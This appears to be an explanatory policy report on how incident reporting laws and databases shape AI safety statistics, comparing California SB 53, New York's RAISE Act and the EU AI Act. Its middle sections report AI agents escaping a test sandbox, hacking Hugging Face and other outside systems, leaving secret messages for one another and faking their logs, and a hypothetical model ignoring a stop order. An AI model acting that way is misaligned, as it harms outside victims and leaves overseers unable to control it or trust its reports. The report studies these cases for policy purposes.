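# When AI regulation changes what incident and compliance statistics measure

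## How an AI safety statistic is produced

AI safety statistics are the figures that governments, companies and researchers use to judge how often AI systems cause harm and how well developers control them. Most are counts or percentages based on counts, such as accidents in a year, flaws that testers found in a model, models above a certain size, or companies that follow a rule. All of them depend on people to notice something, classify it and report it, and regulation changes how people do this. A law that requires companies to report accidents may reduce accidents, but it will usually also increase reports, so the published figure can rise in a year when fewer people were harmed. The figure can also fall while harm grows if a law narrows the definition of an accident.

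Volunteers and researchers compile incident counts from news stories, and regulators compile them from reports that companies must file. Red-team findings come from deliberate attempts to make an AI system fail or behave harmfully, to find its weaknesses. Developers do most of this red-teaming on their own models or hire outsiders to do it. Compute disclosures are developers' statements about training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Compliance rates give the share of companies that follow a rule or have adopted a practice, and usually come from surveys or regulators' checks.

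Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, finds large gaps in what AI developers disclose. Leading developers red-team their models but rarely publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare. Of seven prominent models, only Claude Opus 4.5 had published scores on more than two of the responsible-AI benchmarks in the survey. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades companies on what they publish, fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, with compute among the major gaps in disclosure. Compliance looks better, since the share of businesses with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in a year, though these figures are self-reported.

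Incident counts are the best example of how an AI safety statistic is produced, because they attract the most public attention and depend on the longest chain of people.

### From event to database entry

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a funnel of six filters that an event must pass through before a public incident database counts it: detection, attribution to AI, recording, disclosure and reporting, capture by the database, and scope.

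A hospital case from February 2026 shows what detecting an incident and attributing it to AI can require. According to Atherton (2026) in *AI Incident Roundup*, the quarterly bulletin of the public AI Incident Database (AIID), a reportedly AI-generated sepsis alert nearly led to a dialysis patient receiving intravenous fluids that may have been inappropriate, but a clinician intervened. To detect the problem, someone had to know that fluids, a normal treatment for sepsis, can endanger a patient whose kidneys do not clear them. On a less attentive shift, the patient might have gotten sicker without anyone recognizing that there was an incident to report. To attribute the problem to AI, someone had to know or suspect that the alert used machine learning, since hospitals also run alerts based on simple fixed rules and the two can look alike on a screen.

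Somebody then had to write the episode down, and the account had to become public, although hospitals have few reasons to publicize their near-accidents. A contributor or editor had to find the account and enter it in the AIID. Finally, the case had to fall within the database's scope. The AIID accepts near-harms, so the case became Incident 1374. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs the other large public monitor, counts a case as an "incident" only if harm actually occurred. On a strict reading of its definition, this case is only a "hazard".

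Losses at the filters multiply, so modest differences at each step produce very large differences in what the public sees. If each filter lets through 80% of what reaches it, about 26 events in 100 end up in the database, but if each lets through half, fewer than 2 in 100 do. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the events most likely to get through are sudden, dramatic, plainly AI-related and reported in English, such as a fatal robotaxi collision or a chatbot output that goes viral. Their example of a case unlikely to get through is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No single victim can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the system before anyone identifies the pattern.

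Nobody has measured the loss at every filter, but there is some evidence on detection and attribution. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of failures in generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Cloud providers watch their own systems closely, so monitoring probably misses a larger share of incidents where there is less of it. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) found that more than a third of AIID incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. When a fake video circulates on Facebook, reporters can name the platform but often don't know which tool made the video.

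### Two databases built on the news

The AIID, launched in 2020, collects alleged harms and near-harms to people, property or the environment that involve an AI system. Members of the public submit reports, mostly news articles, and human editors check them and merge those about the same event. Mengesha and colleagues found that by spring 2026 the database held 1,460 incidents drawn from 5,866 submissions. Of those submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, most of whom submit incidents they happen to read about. Their reading habits therefore have a good deal of influence on the best-known series in the field.

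That series recorded 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024, and had stayed below 100 a year until 2022, according to Stanford HAI. Stanford HAI also warns that totals for past years keep changing as editors add older cases. Coverage leans towards English-language media and high-profile events. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. He also said that journalists cover only some real incidents, and that people don't submit all of those to the database.

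Incident counts also depend on how much effort editors put into finding cases. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) listed 101 new entries for August to October 2025. The next three roundups listed 108, 109 and 148, the last covering May to July 2026. At least fifteen of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, where Atherton had noticed manipulated election videos, looked more closely at the local press and worked backwards through earlier cases that foreign media had missed. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021. Atherton cautions readers against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs, and the same caution applies to the quarterly totals, including the rise to 148.

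Entries also differ in how much harm they represent. One of the new records covers more than 8,000 Discord users whom an automated moderation system wrongly banned, and another covers a Florida couple whom scammers targeted with a fake picture of their missing puppy. Each adds one to the total. Sidhu and colleagues list among the field's unsolved problems whether to count one incident or many when one model's failure affects many people or the same failure recurs.

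The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) automates most of the work that volunteers do for the AIID. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. Event Registry, a news platform, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. Language models then sort around 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm; hazards, in which it plausibly could; and unrelated news. A small model discards events that clearly don't fit, and a larger one classifies the rest, first from a summary and then from the individual articles. The event gets the most common label among its articles. Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar entries and merges any that match.

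This broader method records far more cases. Stanford HAI reports a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326 a month, a pace of nearly 4,000 a year. Those figures exclude hazards. With hazards included, OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* grew from about 18,935 entries when the newest was dated 10 November 2026 to about 19,660 when the newest was dated 5 December, or roughly 30 new entries a day.

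Some of those entries are hard to recognise as events. In early December the monitor logged as hazards a speech by the head of MI6 on catastrophic AI risks, a warning about human extinction from the investor Jaan Tallinn and an appeal by Bill Gates to the US Congress. It also logged a fall in the price of Bitcoin, which commentators linked to fears about AI and encryption, twice on the same day. The combined total will therefore rise when prominent people talk more about the dangers of AI. The software is also inconsistent in how it separates incidents from hazards. It labelled a romance scam in Taiwan an incident although bank staff and police had stopped the victim from losing money.

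AIM's pipeline gathers articles on an event for four days. If a court case or an anniversary brings new coverage after that, the software is likely to create a new entry for the old event. Mengesha and colleagues saw this effect when they searched AIM for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general trend stories, 1 individual case remained for 2024 and 3 for 2025.

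The monitor has also changed its method, for reasons unrelated to any law. It used older machine-learning techniques until November 2024, and the OECD has been relabelling the earlier entries with the current process. Until that work is complete, the series contains a break, which is a point where a change in definition, coverage or collection means the figures on either side are not directly comparable.

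Both databases show a steep rise, but they draw on much of the same news, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, which does not depend on journalists, had more mixed results. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident, but among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. These results are not conclusive either, because companies have reasons not to disclose incidents and the survey had no respondents in China.

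### The counting identity

For the purpose of comparing figures before and after a rule, the six filters reduce to a short formula:

**reported count = events × detection rate × share within the definition × reporting rate**

The detection rate is the share of actual events noticed by someone who could report them. It covers attribution, because a harm that nobody connects with AI is not noticed as an AI event. The share within the definition is the proportion of noticed events that meet the criteria of the rule or database. The reporting rate is the share of those qualifying events that people report, and it covers recording, disclosure and capture.

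In an invented example, 1,000 harmful events occur in the year before a reporting rule takes effect. People notice half of them (500), 40% of those meet the definition of an incident (200), and companies report a quarter of those, so the official count is 50. After the rule takes effect, companies take more care, and events fall to 800. Companies also monitor their systems better and notice 60% of the events (480). The definition hasn't changed, so 40% of those still meet it (192). Because companies can now be penalized for not reporting, they report three quarters of the 192, and the official count rises to 144.

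| | Before the rule | After the rule | Ratio, after to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 1,000 | 800 | 0.8 |
| Detection rate | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Share within the definition | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Reporting rate | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Reported count | 50 | 144 | 2.88 |

Events fell by 20%, but reports almost tripled. Because the formula is a product, the count changes by the product of the changes in its parts: 0.8 × 1.2 × 1 × 3 = 2.88. Only the 0.8 describes a change in harm. The other ratios describe changes in measurement, and together they multiply the count by 3.6. Events would have had to fall by 72% just to keep the count at 50, so a rule that works well can easily look like a failure in its first year.

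The count can also fall while harm rises. Suppose events increase by a fifth, from 1,000 to 1,200, while a revised rule halves the share that meets the definition, from 0.4 to 0.2, and the detection and reporting rates stay the same. The count is then 1,200 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 30, down two fifths from 50.

An analyst who has only the two totals, 50 and 144, cannot recover the 0.8. Events might equally have risen by 44% while the reporting rate doubled, since 1.44 × 2 is also 2.88. To narrow the possibilities, the analyst needs outside information about at least some of the factors, such as a bridging factor, which is a conversion ratio estimated from cases that fall under both the old rule and the new one.

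The identity also assumes that each event produces at most one report and that each report corresponds to an event. Mandatory filings with case numbers come fairly close to this, but the self-harm search showed that AIM does not. Applying the formula to AIM would require another term for the number of entries per event.

### Effects on harm and effects on measurement

Legislators usually care about a rule's effect on events, such as when it leads a developer to fix a fault, add a safeguard or withdraw a product. A rule can also affect measurement by changing how events are detected, defined and reported. One requirement often has both effects. A company that must report failures within days will probably install better monitoring, which lets engineers catch some failures before anyone gets hurt and reveals others that nobody would have seen. Both effects begin at about the same date, so a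 jump in the statistic on that date is weak evidence for either.

California offers a rare chance to see how much an incident count depends on the system that produces it, because two systems have counted self-driving car incidents there over the same period. Companies that test self-driving cars on the state's public roads must report each collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days or face penalties, and must also report how far their cars drove. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares those reports with the AIID's self-driving incidents, which are drawn from news coverage, from January 2019 to February 2025. The AIID series never exceeded 4 incidents a month, while the mandatory series reached 22.

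The mandatory reports and the AIID were only weakly correlated, at 0.123 on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Shifting one series by up to six months in either direction did not produce a statistically significant match. The same algorithm, run on both series, detected five lasting shifts in level in the mandatory reports and three in the AIID, and only two coincided.

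Some of this mismatch is to be expected. The AIID data include a few crashes outside California, and a series with so many months without a recorded crash will correlate poorly with almost any other. Mandatory reports also include minor collisions that no newspaper would cover, so the state's larger count does not mean that it captures more cases of serious harm. Still, self-driving cars are among the most closely watched AI systems. If news reports cannot track changes in the official crash counts, there is little reason to expect them to do better for hiring software or medical triage.

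### Exposure

Even a perfect count of events doesn't show how much use produced them. Exposure is the amount of use in which incidents could occur, such as miles driven or tasks run, and dividing events by exposure gives a rate. In the invented example, suppose AI systems ran 1 million tasks in the year before the rule and 1.6 million in the year after. The rate of harm halved, from one event per 1,000 tasks to one per 2,000, while the number of events fell by only 20%. If the rule had instead led companies to withdraw products and tasks had fallen to 500,000, the rate would have risen to 1.6 events per 1,000 tasks. Each remaining use would have been more dangerous on average, even though fewer people were harmed in total.

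A count of harms alone does not measure risk, which combines how likely harm is with how severe it is. The count doesn't show how many opportunities for harm there were, and it usually isn't weighted by severity. Santoro (2026) points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that reported harms could double because systems fail more often, because reporting or detection improved, or because use doubled. Regulation adds another possible cause, since it can change the definition of the harms being counted.

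The miles that companies report are a good denominator for self-driving car incidents. Abraham and colleagues found that from December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents was flat while incidents per million miles drifted downwards. The downward trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the data are consistent with safety improving as fleets grew, but don't establish it.

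Chatbots have no equivalent of a car's odometer, so researchers have to estimate how much people use them. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations Americans had with chatbots in which they sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They started from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and scaled it to the whole market. This gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harmful conversations therefore rose by a factor of about 1.7 while the total tripled, so harm per conversation fell by nearly half. After allowing for rough margins of error, they estimated a 59% probability that use was growing while harm per use fell.

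The estimate is more fragile than it looks. The researchers calculated the harm figure by multiplying the exposure figure by the proportion of bad responses, which they took from OpenAI's own tests of successive models. The fall in the rate therefore assumes that every other company's chatbot improved as much as OpenAI reported its own did. The estimated fall may well be right. The growth in use is harder to doubt, and anyone who looked only at the rising number of harmful conversations would have missed that growth.

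Rougher proxies exist for AI as a whole. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that business spending on the most advanced AI grew by over 300% in 2025. The AIID's count rose by 55% that year, so incidents per dollar fell sharply. But many AIID entries concern scams and fake videos, which have little to do with corporate budgets, and spending is a poor measure of use when prices change. The OECD notes on its monitor's front page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share depends partly on journalists' interest in AI, so a wave of product launches would lower it without making anyone safer.

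The choice of denominator can change the rate. Santoro gives three candidates for hospitals: every output of a model, every clinical decision that an AI recommendation informed, and every patient encounter in which an AI system was active. A single stay can generate hundreds of outputs that no clinician looks at. If 10 patients are harmed in 1,000 stays, and each stay involves 200 outputs, the hospital can truthfully report one harm per 100 stays or one per 20,000 outputs.

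## What counts as a reportable AI incident

A law that requires companies to report incidents has to define them, and the definition limits what the official count can include. A reportable incident is an event that meets the legal definition, so a company must report it to an authority. Most definitions include a reporting threshold, the severity, cost or size above which a report is due. A law's coverage is the set of companies, systems and places to which it applies. Events below the threshold or outside the coverage are not counted, even if they were major news.

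These duties are recent. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted them for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. California passed its law that September, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. Meanwhile, AI models under test at several companies have broken into outside systems. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that none of these break-ins has clearly met the American definition of a reportable incident.

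### California's definition

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires these developers to report every "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The definition has four limbs, and an event qualifies if it fits any one of them:

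1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves), modifies them or takes a copy, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

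A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

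Under these conditions, a minor harm can be reportable while a much larger one is not. If a developer loses control of a model and someone sprains a wrist as a result, the developer must file a report. If the same loss of control destroys $900 million of property but injures nobody, no report is due unless the model also deceived its developer. Bad medical advice that killed 60 people would probably not qualify either, because giving bad advice is not on the list and is hard to describe as a loss of control. The same is true of the chatbot conversations about self-harm, which Mengesha and colleagues estimated to number in the millions. California's count will therefore provide almost no information about the most common ways chatbots may hurt people.

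The exclusion for evaluations applies only to the part of the definition that covers deception. Testers often set up situations designed to elicit deception from a model, and when the model does deceive them, they learn something and nothing has gone wrong. If such results were reportable, the developers that tested most would have the worst incident records.

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both deadlines apply only once an event meets the definition of a critical safety incident. If a model escapes on Monday and seems likely to hurt someone on Wednesday, the escape does not yet meet that definition, and neither deadline has started, unless the model also deceived its developer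 in the way the definition requires.

The 24-hour rule also makes the count less certain. The law lets developers send an urgent disclosure to the police instead of the Office of Emergency Services, and it makes the 15-day duty "subject to" the urgent one. A cautious developer would report to both, but one that read the law narrowly might tell only the police, and a very serious incident could then be missing from the office's files.

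Late amendments to SB 53 almost certainly lowered the expected number of reportable incidents. *SB 53* (2025), a September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the changes that the bill's sponsors made to meet objections, including one that limited certain categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a commentary on the bill, traces the words "death or bodily injury" to these amendments. The threshold for a catastrophe also fell, from more than 100 deaths in the version that the committee analysed in July to more than 50 in the final law. The harm requirement should exclude more incidents than the lower threshold adds, because AI models have escaped their developers' control many times without injuring anyone, and no known incident has come near 50 deaths.

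### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that it had been hacked. Days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. The public broadcaster KQED reported in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that OpenAI had been internally testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them. The models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently because they had worked out that the test answers might be there. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions in a matter of hours, and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had connected it to its own test.

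An investigation by the research nonprofit METR later found that OpenAI's agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to a summary by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Around 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified at a California Assembly hearing on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. On that view, the state's official count should exclude the best-known AI incident of the year, even though it easily meets the much looser criteria of the AI Incident Database.

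Snow's conclusion is easy to follow for most of the definition. Nobody stole or altered a frontier model's weights in a way that caused injury. The models did evade OpenAI's control and carry out a cyberattack without human supervision, and both are on the list of conduct for catastrophic risk, but there is no sign of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI plainly lost control of its models, but there are no reports that anyone was hurt.

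The deception criterion is harder to dismiss. The statute's exclusion for evaluations applies only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which here means deceiving the developer. OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking, so there is a fair argument that the exclusion does not cover an agent that fakes its logs during the test. KQED's report, however, treats the exclusion as covering OpenAI's test.

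The remaining requirement is that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law doesn't specify how large an increase is material or what baseline to use. A developer could argue that its models acted only to pass a test. Someone else could reply that hundreds of agents cooperating on an unauthorized cyberattack and concealing it is a clear enough demonstration. The developer makes this judgment first, because it decides whether to file a report.

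Snow testified on August 10, more than two weeks before METR published its investigation. On August 18, *AISN #79*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), was still reporting new details of how the agents had cooperated. When Mission Local asked about the case in September, a spokesperson for the office replied that the law was not meant to capture every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The reply doesn't address the faked logs, though it is a reasonable account of what the legislature wanted. A law that covered every such incident would flood the office with reports of stolen passwords and phishing emails.

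Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Wiener told Mission Local that it had "multiple state pathways" that could have applied, and its final text partly supports him. It would have given developers 72 hours to report any safety incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including one in which a model autonomously did something no user had requested. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the risk of a critical harm, which broadly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, had demonstrably risen. But SB 1047 did not require that anyone had been hurt, as most of SB 53 does.

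### What a zero would mean

From January 1, 2027, SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to produce an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, according to the text of the reporting section on Counsel Stack, a legal database. The first public count may well be zero, given Snow's testimony and the record of 2026.

If any factor in the counting identity is zero, the count is zero. Suppose that AI models broke out of their test environments 40 times in 2026 and 80 times in 2027, but never injured anyone or met the deception limb. The share within the definition would be zero in both years, and so would the count, even though breakouts doubled. The count would also be zero if developers had failed to notice qualifying incidents, or had noticed them and not reported them.

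Nobody outside the companies can easily tell these cases apart, because reports are confidential and an outsider can't check whether a developer filed one. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies that had been breached and government evaluators, with no visible contribution from mandatory reporting systems.

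Even with perfect detection and reporting, one year without an incident would be weak evidence that such incidents are very rare. If qualifying incidents occur independently at an average of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in a year is e^(−λ), which is about 5% when λ is three. A year with no incidents is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about three a year. That rate would be alarming, because each incident would involve a death, an injury, a catastrophe or a model seriously deceiving its developer.

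A low figure above zero would also be hard to interpret. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from members of the public, who can file through the same Cal OES portal. If it counts public reports that it judges valid, the total will depend partly on how many public reports its staff have time to read. The annual figure covers incidents reviewed since the last report, whenever they happened, so a slow review in December would move a case into the following year. And because the information is anonymized, readers might not know whether a count of two included an event they had already read about.

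Developers may also be able to stop reporting to California without breaking the law. If the office designates a federal rule with equivalent or stricter reporting requirements, a developer can comply with SB 53 by following that rule, which need not require any report to California. A federal reporting channel may be coming. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how, in October, the White House's AI task force put a defence official in charge of designing a process for AI companies to flag incidents. If California accepted such a process as equivalent, its count could fall to zero while companies reported more than before.

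The reports can still be useful. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as an attempt to generate evidence about AI risks as a basis for later policy. A count of zero incidents would be more informative if the office also published how many reports it received, how many it rejected as below the threshold, and why. The law does not require this breakdown but seems to allow it as "aggregated information".

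### The proposal to expand reporting

California may change its definition of a reportable incident soon after it publishes its first figure. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting recommendations, released on November 18, would "expand safety incident reporting" and set baseline standards for all AI companies (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Newsom leaves office in January, but his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation (Newsroom America, 2026, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*).

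The announcement justifies the changes by citing "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The state therefore knows of dozens of events that its own reporting law does not clearly cover. Defining them as reportable would raise the count from around zero to dozens, even if nothing else changed.

The size of the jump would depend on the wording. GovAI recommends that legislators require reports of near misses and of incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Including incidents during evaluation would add cases like the Hugging Face one. Including near misses could add many more, because every escape that a company stops in time might qualify. If the legislature also extended reporting to smaller developers, an analyst would have to separate the effect of covering more companies from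 the effect of the broader definition.

Any of these changes would create a break in the series that would be unusually hard to repair. The normal remedy is to multiply the old counts by a bridging factor, but if the old rule gives a count of zero, no factor can produce the new count. The alternative is to reclassify the events of 2026 under the new definition.

Suppose the official count of breakouts is zero in 2026, and developers report 20 in the first year of a wider rule. Researchers then find 25 publicly known breakouts from 2026 that the wider rule would have covered. The official count has risen from 0 to 20, but the reconstructed comparison suggests a fall from 25 to 20. The true fall is probably larger, because the 25 include only cases that somebody disclosed or discovered. If Becerra signs a wider law, the state could make such reconstructions much easier with a one-time request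 for everything in developers' 2026 records that the new definition would have covered.

### New York's shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Fischer and Presta find that the act and Illinois's SB 315, which also has a 72-hour deadline, use essentially the same definition of an incident as California. The shorter deadline should get information to officials sooner, but it won't by itself bring in events that California's definition leaves out. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal. A 72-hour deadline might not have made that report faster, because the breach did not clearly meet the laws' definition of an incident.

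The deadline might still have a small effect on the count. Three days is often too short to establish what a model did, so developers may report events that later turn out not to qualify. If New York counts reports as they arrive and California counts incidents after review, New York's total could be higher even if the events were identical. A serious incident at one large developer could also produce reports in California, New York and Illinois, and anyone who added up the three states' totals would count it three times. Anonymized figures would make the duplicates hard to find.

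Neither state requires reports about less powerful models, although California encourages developers to file them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a memo responding to New York's new regulation, describes this as a serious gap. It cites a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models, running locally, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If someone released such a worm, the model behind it might be too small for either law to apply, in which case neither state would count the incident, however much damage it did.

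### The European Union's definition

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. On paper, this definition is far broader than SB 53's. It has no minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage, and a discriminatory hiring tool could qualify without injuring anyone.

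Two duties use the definition. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report to national market surveillance authorities, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains. The deadline is normally 15 days, but it is 10 days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", to report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for these models. The law sets no fixed deadline for these reports but requires them "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

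The Commission published draft guidelines on Article 73 in September 2025 and, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) records, took comments on them until November 7. Several details in the draft would affect a count:

- Misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour can all be incidents or malfunctions, according to DLA Piper (2025). They become serious incidents only if one of the listed harms follows.
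- A system is a direct cause if the harm would not have occurred without it, and an indirect cause if the harm is a secondary effect. Including indirect causes makes the definition wider, but leaves more room for disagreement.
- The deadline starts when a provider knows of a potentially serious incident and has established a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Taylor Wessing (2025) adds that the provider can send an incomplete report first. A provider that is slow to investigate the cause may therefore be slow to enter the count.

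Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* criticizes the draft for assuming that an incident is one system failing on one occasion. This is a problem for statistics because the draft gives little guidance on how many incidents to count in the Hugging Face case, which involved one victim, several models and about 700 agents.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, to December 2, 2027, for some systems and August 2, 2028, for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Providers had been preparing for August 2026. Because Article 73 reports concern high-risk systems, the postponement in practice delays those reports too. It doesn't affect the duties for general-purpose models, which began in August 2025 and which the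 AI Office has been able to enforce since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. EU figures for 2026 and most of 2027 will therefore consist mainly of incidents involving a small number of powerful models. A jump in 2028 could simply mean that the figures had begun to include hiring software, credit scoring and other high-risk uses.

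For general-purpose models, the EU's Code of Practice sets the reporting deadlines that the AI Act leaves out. The code is voluntary, but OpenAI and several other leading developers have signed it. It gives signatories two days to make a first report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The Act's list of harms has no equivalent category for cybersecurity breaches, so a breach that harms nobody can be a serious incident under the code but might not be one under the Act.

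Lawyers disagree about whether the Hugging Face case was reportable. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition arguably does not cover it, and note that the Commission's guidance, which does include cybersecurity breaches, is not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the case was reportable but that similar incidents in the future may not be. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI attributed the break-in to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it had not yet released, so one could argue that part of the incident was exempt.

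The European Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organizations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute how far the AI Act reaches. The Commission's decision will affect later incident counts. If it establishes that escapes from testing are reportable, companies will report more of them even though the text of the law has not changed.

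OpenAI's incidents have so far entered the EU's records in different ways. According to a report carried by Euronext at the end of July, officials said the company had informed them about the Hugging Face incident "bilaterally" before the news became public. OpenAI later filed an incident report about agents that had hijacked a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes it as the first serious incident report of the new enforcement era, although the episode caused no damage. In September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported a Commission spokesperson's confirmation that OpenAI had filed no formal report on an incident involving RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. A count of formal reports since August would therefore include the wiki incident but not RubyGems, and quite possibly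 not Hugging Face, the most serious of the three.

### One event under three laws

Suppose that on March 1, 2027, a developer discovers that a frontier model it sells in America and Europe has ignored an instruction to stop and broken into a hospital group's booking system. The developer has signed the EU code, and the model did not deceive the developer. Staff restore the system in two days at a cost of $2 million, and nobody is hurt. In a worse version, a patient dies because the outage delayed their treatment.

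| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the duty | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2025 for powerful general-purpose models; December 2027 or August 2028 for high-risk systems |
| Nobody is hurt | Not reportable: no injury, and damage far below $1 billion | Not reportable, for the same reasons | Disputed under the Act; under the code, due by March 6 as a serious cybersecurity breach |
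| A patient dies | Due by March 16 as a loss of control causing death, or by March 2 if others are in imminent danger | Due by March 4 | Due by March 6 as a breach, and by March 11 as a death |
| Effect on the count | 0, or 1 if the patient dies | 0, or 1 if the patient dies | 0 or 1, or 1 if the patient dies |

The model behaves identically in both versions, and whether it kills someone depends on who needed treatment during those two days. Both versions are equally informative to a regulator who wants to know how often developers lose control of their models, but only the one in which someone dies counts under the American laws. The EU figure may include both, so if California reported no incidents for 2027 and the EU reported one, both figures could describe the same break-in.

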